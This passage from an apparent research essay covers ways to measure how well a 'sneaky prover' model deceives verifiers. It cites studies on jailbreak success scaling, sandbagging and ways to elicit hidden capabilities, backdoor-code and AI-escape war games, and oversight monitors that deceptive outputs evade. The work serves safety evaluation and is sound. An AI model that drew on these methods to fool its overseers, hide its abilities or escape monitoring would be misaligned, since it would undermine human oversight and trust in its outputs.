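It takes 29 runs to bring the chance below 5%. With ten or more runs, the right-hand column is roughly 300% divided by the number of runs, so ruling out a 1% chance per run would take about 300 runs.

The same arithmetic applies to comparisons between verifiers. Suppose two of five attackers break the round 1 verifier and none of five breaks the round 4 verifier. If the two verifiers were equally easy to exploit, both successes would fall on the round 1 verifier 22% of the time. With four successes against none, the probability drops to 2.4%. A team should also train the same number of attackers against every verifier, because the best of ten tends to do better than the best of five even against the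 same verifier.

These figures assume that the runs are independent and that the procedure can succeed. Repeated runs of the chess attack gave similar results, but if the attacker failed because it never got a first win, further repeats would probably have failed for the same reason. After several failures, changing the reward, the starting model or the size of the attacker is likely to reveal more than changing the random seed. The reward spread within each batch can help show whether the attackers were still learning when they failed.

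Generous testing takes a lot of compute. Suppose training consists of five rounds of 4,000 prover steps, or 20,000 steps in total. Running five attackers against each of the five verifiers for 64,000 steps each takes 1.6 million steps, 80 times as many. Testing only the verifiers from rounds 0, 1 and 4 reduces that to 48 times. A team that only needs to know whether the final verifier meets a fixed standard, such as accepting fewer than 5% of wrong solutions, can stop as soon as the verifier clearly fails that standard against one attacker on fresh problems. Otherwise, the team has to finish every run.

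## Measuring the sneaky prover's skill apart from the verifier

Testing a frozen verifier with new attackers doesn't show whether the original sneaky prover got weaker during training. If it did, its later solutions were poor training data for the verifier, and more rounds of the same training won't help. Researchers also need to know how competent an attacker is to interpret its failure. They can check this indirectly by running the attack on a control verifier that it should break, or they can measure the attacker's skill directly.

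The fooling rate changes whenever the verifier does, so it can't isolate the sneaky prover's skill. Researchers can instead measure how often the prover's answers are wrong, how well it solves problems, whether it fools verifiers from outside the training run, and how subtle and varied its errors are.

### Role compliance

Role compliance is the share of the sneaky prover's answers that are wrong, as its role requires. A program can compute it without a verifier. In their main runs, Kirchner and colleagues tracked when the sneaky prover's accuracy fell below 10%, and in the runs with the simpler reward they required it to fall below 5%.

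A sneaky prover can give mostly wrong answers because it lacks skill, even if it isn't following its role. The base model that Kim and Lee started from solved only 9.6% of test problems, so if it ignored an instruction to deceive and tried its best, it would still be wrong more than 90% of the time and would meet the 10% cut-off.

Testing the prover on problems it can reliably solve avoids counting honest mistakes as deliberate errors. Suppose that, with an ordinary prompt, the prover solves 400 of 1,000 problems on at least nine attempts out of ten. If it gets 380 of those 400 wrong in the sneaky role, the role must be responsible for nearly all the errors. Wrong answers to the other 600 problems may be honest mistakes.

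A sneaky prover's deliberately wrong answers may still be unconvincing. In the 2024 runs with the simpler reward, the sneaky prover's accuracy fell quickly, but the verifier's scores for its wrong solutions rose more slowly. A prover saved partway through one of those rounds could have had high compliance and little skill at deception. High compliance is therefore not evidence that the prover is a strong adversary, though a lack of compliance can explain a low fooling rate.

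### Task skill

Researchers can check whether a sneaky prover has lost the mathematical ability needed to write subtle errors by giving the same weights an ordinary prompt and measuring how many problems the model solves. The 2024 algorithm provides this measurement automatically because one network plays both the helpful and sneaky roles. The helpful prover's accuracy rose over the rounds, so the network that wrote the later sneaky solutions had not become worse at maths.

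The test is harder to interpret for an attacker that plays only the sneaky role. After thousands of training steps that reward wrong answers, it may also answer ordinary prompts incorrectly, which would make its mathematical ability look lost when it was only suppressed.

Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) created a similar model in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*. They used reinforcement learning to train a small language model to answer multiple-choice questions wrongly when the prompt suggested an evaluation, and correctly otherwise. The model got 85% right without the cue and 4% with it. By changing a few of the model's internal activations while the cue was present, the researchers recovered about 99% of the difference in accuracy, so the training had suppressed the ability without removing it. A sneaky prover also earns reward for being convincing,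 which could change its weights in other ways.

Accuracy on maths problems doesn't show a decline that affects only deception, since a prover that has come to rely on one trick may solve as many problems as before. Accuracy also matters less when the sneaky prover receives the true answer, as it did in Kim and Lee's experiments.

### A panel of outside verifiers

Measuring skill at deception directly requires a verifier, but it doesn't have to be the one in training. Researchers can assemble a panel of verifiers that this prover never trained against, freeze them, and use the same panel in every round. With A(P, W) for the share of prover P's wrong solutions that verifier W accepts, the prover's score against a panel of m verifiers is

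S(P) = (1/m) × [A(P, W₁) + … + A(P, Wₘ)].

Because the panel never changes, a difference between S(P₁) and S(P₄) must come from the provers or from sampling error. Saved verifiers from the same run make a poor panel, since they learned from that run's provers and may have quirks specific to that run.

Suppose the false-acceptance rate in the training log falls from 50% to 20%. If the panel's average only moves from 35% to 36%, the prover has probably kept its skill, and the fall is more likely due to the verifier. If the panel's average drops to 12%, the prover has either become weaker or specialised in fooling its own verifier. Attackers trained to get past one particular model often do badly against newer ones (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025, *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*).

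Which errors count as skilful depends on the verifiers in the panel. *Trust but Verify* (2026) held the prover fixed and changed the verifier. With the small model GPT-5.4-mini as verifier, the answers that passed with high confidence in graduate-level chemistry were all correct, and their accuracy was 46.2 percentage points above that of the rest. In physics, the gap was only 9.9 points. According to the paper, a checker can catch a faulty inference in chemistry without much expertise, but needs to know physics to question a confident wrong intuition. A panel of small verifiers could therefore overrate a prover that relies on false factual claims and underrate one that relies on subtle reasoning errors.

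Panel members should also be neither too easy nor too hard to fool. Panfilov and colleagues paired 22 attackers with 29 target models, and four early Llama models were much harder to break than other models of similar ability. If every panel member were that robust, strong and weak provers would both score close to zero.

A prover's measured skill also depends on the number of attempts. In one experiment from the same study, an attacker wrote 25 attacks for each harmful request and a separate judge model ranked them. A more capable judge raised the success rate of the top-ranked attack but hardly changed the chance that at least one of the 25 succeeded. Researchers should therefore record a prover's score both on a single attempt and over many.

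### Subtlety of the errors

Kirchner and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate the validity of small portions of the sneaky prover's wrong solutions. Over the training rounds, the average rating rose, but the lowest rating in each solution stayed very low. The later solutions still contained a flaw that GPT-4 could detect, but more of the work around it was sound. This is the best evidence in the 2024 paper that the sneaky prover's skill had not declined, because a prover losing skill would probably make more mistakes in each solution.

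One solution from late in round 0 shows how obvious the early errors could be. In the problem, the first of three exams takes 45 minutes, the second takes twice as long, and all three together take three hours. The prover correctly gets 90 minutes for the second exam, but then adds 45 and 90 to get 110, converts three hours to 150 minutes, and subtracts 110 from 150 to get 33 minutes for the third exam. The correct answer is 45 minutes.

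A prover can raise its average step score by padding its solutions with harmless steps. Suppose a judge gives each valid step a 1 and each flawed step a 0. A four-step solution with one flaw averages 0.75, while a ten-step solution with the same flaw averages 0.9. The minimum is 0 in both cases, and would rise only if the judge began to miss the flaw. In the 2024 results, errors became more localised, but GPT-4 could still find them.

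Some late solutions contained obvious errors. Late in round 3, the prover had to work out how many trees a man must cut down if he burns five logs a day from November 1 to February 28 and each tree gives 75 logs. Its solution counted 11 days in November, subtracted 11 from 28 to get 14, and divided 70 by 75 to get about 16.7. It gave 17 as the answer instead of the correct 8, and the verifier still scored it highly.

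The prover wrote its calculations in a marked format, so a program could check the arithmetic without a judge. The program would find the false subtraction and division here, and the division error in the earlier round 3 paint problem. It would not catch the claim about November, or an error in turning the words of a problem into equations. Counting arithmetic errors separately would show whether a prover had moved on to errors that a calculator can't catch.

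A judge that rates steps one by one can also overlook a missing step. In one of Kim and Lee's problems, a library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and the question asks for the total, which is 168. Before training, the sneaky translator reached 168 partway through, added another 42 to get 210, and ended by saying that the verifier would be convinced. By round 8, each line of its working was true, but it left out the final addition and gave the second day's 126 books as the answer.

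The untrained solver gave the same wrong answer to that problem when it was trying to answer correctly. The most convincing deliberate errors may look just like honest mistakes, so researchers can't tell from a single solution whether the prover has learned to deceive. They need to compare many solutions from different rounds.

Model judges also make mistakes. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) tested how well language models check proofs. The most common failure, for models at every level of ability, was rejecting a correct proof because of an error that didn't exist. Models also sometimes rejected a wrong proof without finding its mistake. A very low minimum rating is therefore weak evidence that the judge found the real flaw.

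Rating correct solutions the same way, as Kirchner and colleagues did, gives a baseline for false alarms. Researchers could also plant errors at known steps and count how often the judge finds them. The judge should stay the same in every round and ideally come from a different model family than the prover. In the 2024 experiment, the judge and prover both came from the GPT-4 family, so they may have shared blind spots.

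### The human pilot

Kirchner and colleagues also showed sneaky solutions to ten paid raters, who had one minute to judge each. The share they judged correctly was fairly high but fell over the rounds. If this result is reliable, the sneaky prover was learning to write errors that people find harder to spot, although it was trained only to fool a small model.

The researchers warn that this pilot study may have been flawed. The raters saw the solutions in order of round, starting with round 0, over about a month, and the researchers suspect that learning or fatigue affected the data.

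If raters got better at catching errors with practice, the solutions became harder to judge by more than the drop in accuracy. Fatigue could lower accuracy even if the solutions never changed. For example, suppose accuracy fell from 85% to 75%. If practice had raised accuracy by 5 points, the later solutions would be 15 points harder to judge. If fatigue had lowered it by 10 points, they would be no harder.

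Fatigue is the more serious concern because it could have produced the whole effect. In the main human study, raters were never told whether their judgments were right. If the pilot raters weren't either, they had little feedback to learn from.

Another result from the pilot gives some evidence against a large fatigue effect. The same raters judged solutions from provers rewarded only for the verifier's score, and their accuracy did not differ significantly between rounds. Strong fatigue should have lowered their accuracy on these solutions too. But with ten raters, the study could have missed a real drop in accuracy. The solutions may also have become easier to judge, which would have hidden any fatigue.

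The raters may also have become more willing to approve solutions in general. To rule this out, researchers would need the raters' judgments of correct solutions from the same sessions.

The main study had a much better design. Kirchner and colleagues randomly assigned solutions to 75 raters, gave each rater a balance of correct and wrong ones, and limited everyone to four hours in total to prevent learning and fatigue. They collected nearly 16,000 judgments and excluded four raters who did no better than chance. But it covered the helpful prover, the untrained prover and a prover trained only for correct answers, so it provides no evidence about the sneaky one.

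A replication could use the main study's design for sneaky solutions. If the study had to run for a month, researchers could include the same small set of round 0 solutions every week, with different problems for each rater to prevent memorisation. Any change in accuracy on that set would come from the raters.

Even without the human result, the GPT-4 ratings make a general decline in the sneaky prover unlikely. Each round's prover started from the same weights, so if its errors became more localised, the most likely reason is that the new verifier no longer rewarded solutions full of mistakes. But rounds in the main runs lasted until the sneaky prover caught up with the helpful one, and a run with short rounds of fixed length might produce much weaker sneaky provers in later rounds.

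### Variety of the errors

To measure how far a prover relies on a few tricks, researchers can sort its errors into categories and reduce the counts to a single number. With pₖ for the share of errors in category k, the effective number of categories is

N = exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ).

If the errors are spread evenly over five categories, N is 5, and if they all fall into one, N is 1.

| Kind of error | Round 1 | Round 4 |
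|---|---|---|
| Misread question | 30% | 5% |
| Wrong unit | 25% | 5% |
| Arithmetic slip | 20% | 85% |
| Missing step | 15% | 3% |
| False fact | 10% | 2% |
| Effective number of categories | 4.7 | 1.9 |

In this invented example, the round 4 prover relies mostly on arithmetic slips. A verifier that resists this prover may still accept solutions with missing steps.

The categories can come from the solutions themselves. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, did this for a simulated war game in which an AI tries to escape from a company's control. They had Gemini 2.5 describe the strategies in 100 game summaries, merged the descriptions by hand into eight categories, and had a model rate how much each player used each one. Models of different ability used similar mixtures of strategies.

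An untrained model that makes every kind of mistake would have a high N even if the verifier caught all of them, so variety alone doesn't show skill. A more useful measure counts only the errors that fool at least one member of the outside panel. It would still miss differences within a category, since one arithmetic slip may be much harder to spot than another that is equally common. The results also depend on a judge that can identify the actual error, so it helps to check calculations with a program first.

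### Whether general ability predicts skill at deception

General ability is much easier to measure than skill at deception because public benchmarks exist for it. If general ability predicted skill at deception, a benchmark score could replace most of these tests.

Panfilov and colleagues found a close relationship between attackers' ability and their success at jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply with harmful requests. They used open models as attackers, after fine-tuning them on about 1,500 harmful examples to remove their refusals. The attackers used four published methods on 50 harmful requests, with up to 25 attempts at each. Ability was measured by the score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. The attackers' average success rate rose almost linearly with that score, with a rank correlation above 0.84.

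Against a particular target, success depended on the gap between the attacker's score a and the target's score t. The researchers defined the gap as

δ = logit(a) − logit(t), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

Their median curve over the targets, which left out the early Llama models, was

logit(success rate) = 1.73δ − 0.79.

An attacker that scores 62%, about the level of the strongest in the study, would succeed on about 68% of requests against a target that scores 40%, 31% against one that also scores 62%, and 9% against one that scores 80%.

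The curve uses general ability as a stand-in for the target's defences, which can be misleading. The early Llama models were more robust than their scores predicted, and Panfilov and colleagues suspect that intensive safety training was the reason. A verifier goes through similar training in every round, so a far more capable prover may fool it less often than the curve predicts, which is almost every time.

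Engels and colleagues found that the relationship between a model's Chatbot Arena rating and its skill as an attacker or overseer depends on the task. They rated each model separately in the two roles, using the results of four games in which one language model tries to get past another that oversees it. Chatbot Arena ratings come from people voting on which of two chatbots gave the better response.

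| Game | What the attacker tries to do | Attacker's skill in more capable models |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Hide its identity from the other players | Higher |
| Debate | Convince a judge of its assigned answer | About the same |
| Backdoor Code | Hide a malicious flaw in a program | Higher |
| Wargames | Escape from a monitored AI company | About the same |

They modelled the relationship between general ability and skill at deception as a line with a flat stretch at each end. Below some level of general ability a model can't play the game at all, and above some higher level further ability doesn't improve its play. If a prover is on either flat stretch, a change in its general ability won't affect its skill at deception.

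The Backdoor Code results are the closest to prover–verifier training. An attacker had to alter a program so that it still passed its original tests but gave a wrong output on an input the attacker chose. The overseer then judged whether the program contained a backdoor. More capable models succeeded more often, but only because more of their backdoors worked. Their working backdoors were no more likely to escape detection than those of weaker models.

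The fooling rate depends on the same two factors, so a rising benchmark score would be poor evidence that a prover's errors had become subtler.

Engels and colleagues only prompted their attackers, and acknowledge that fine-tuning models to deceive would be more realistic. They left Claude 3.5 Haiku out of Wargames because it often refused to play. Training can matter far more than general ability, as it did for the attackers in the Microsoft experiments.

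Both capability studies compare different models, but the sneaky provers from successive rounds usually share a base model. Their benchmark scores may be nearly identical even if only one has learned to deceive. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that their framework may not cover cases where training turns a weak model into a strong attacker. General ability is therefore useful for choosing which model to train as an attacker, but not for detecting whether a particular sneaky prover has become worse at deceiving the verifier.

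It is also unclear which abilities matter. In the jailbreak study, attackers' success correlated more strongly with their scores in subjects such as psychology and philosophy than in science and maths. Panfilov and colleagues speculate that jailbreaking and the former subjects both depend on understanding people, but a correlation can't establish this. The skills needed to fool a maths verifier may be quite different.

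### Skill that the prover does not show

All these tests measure what the prover does, so a prover that can deceive but doesn't will look like one that can't. One possible cause is reluctance learned in safety training. Another is training a model not to refuse openly, which Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) warn in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* could instead teach it to sandbag, that is, to conceal its true abilities by underperforming without saying so. A sneaky prover trained this way might accept its role and then write unconvincing errors.

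Researchers usually elicit a model's hidden ability by giving it better instructions, showing it examples, or fine-tuning it. Instructions alone may change little, as with the deceptive provers in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*.

Most evidence about elicitation comes from models that researchers have deliberately locked. A password-locked model performs badly unless the prompt contains a certain password, so researchers can verify that the ability remains. Taylor and colleagues had one team create five models, two of them sandbagging, and asked another team to identify which ones were sandbagging. The second team used prompts, transcripts and measurements of the models' activations, but classified only one of the five correctly.

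In the next phase, the team could also train the models. Training on a single correct demonstration of the test task restored the full performance of every sandbagging model, while demonstrations from other tasks did not work. But training on the test-task demonstration also improved some models that were not sandbagging, and the team still classified only two of the five models correctly. Taylor and colleagues caution that it may be easier to elicit full performance from password-locked models than from models that underperform for their own reasons.

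*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) found the opposite pattern in tests of several methods on password-locked Mistral models.

| Method | Accuracy, base model | Accuracy, instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Five examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 51.4% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer | 57.0% | 50.3% |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights | 39.2% | 21.5% |
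| Fine-tuning all weights | 28.2% | 17.8% |
| Adding noise to the weights | 15.6% | 15.5% |

Prompting with examples worked far better here than fine-tuning, whose results varied widely between repeated trials. The models, locks and fine-tuning procedures all differed from those of Taylor and colleagues, so it is hard to tell which difference caused the conflicting results. Since each method can fail where another succeeds, researchers should try several and treat the best result as a lower bound, as with attackers.

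Le and colleagues compared a model's internal activations when it answered honestly and when it underperformed, and found a direction in which the two differed. They then set the model's position along that direction to its honest value, without changing any weights. In one locked model, the position was −28 when locked and +68 when unlocked. Performance stayed low until the position had moved about 60% of the way, to around +30, and then rose sharply. Moving it to zero recovered only 26% of the lost accuracy.

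The method recovered at least 94% of the lost accuracy in 11 password-locked models, and two to five pairs of honest and underperforming examples were enough to find the direction. It failed on models whose abilities researchers had disrupted with a different technique, circuit-breaking. The direction also depended on whether the underperformance came from a prompt, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, so a direction found in one kind of model may not work in another.

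Applying it to a sneaky prover would require examples of the prover deceiving well. A prover that sometimes fools the outside panel can provide them. If it never does, fine-tuning is more practical. The examples should be convincing wrong solutions, perhaps from an earlier round's prover, and not just good maths, because demonstrations from other tasks did not help in the auditing game. In all of these studies, the hidden ability was answering questions or writing code, so the results may not carry over to skill at deception.

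Fine-tuning can also teach a skill the prover never had, so researchers can fine-tune the base model on the same demonstrations as a control. Suppose the panel accepts 5% of the wrong solutions from both the base model and the round 4 prover, and fine-tuning on ten demonstrations raises the rates to 15% and 45% respectively. The round 4 prover gained 30 points more than the base model, which suggests that it already had much of the skill. If both rose to about 15%, there would be no sign of hidden skill beyond what the base model has.

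The elicited prover can then attack the round 4 verifier. If the verifier accepts far more of the prover's wrong solutions than it did in the training log, the prover was not using its skill during training.
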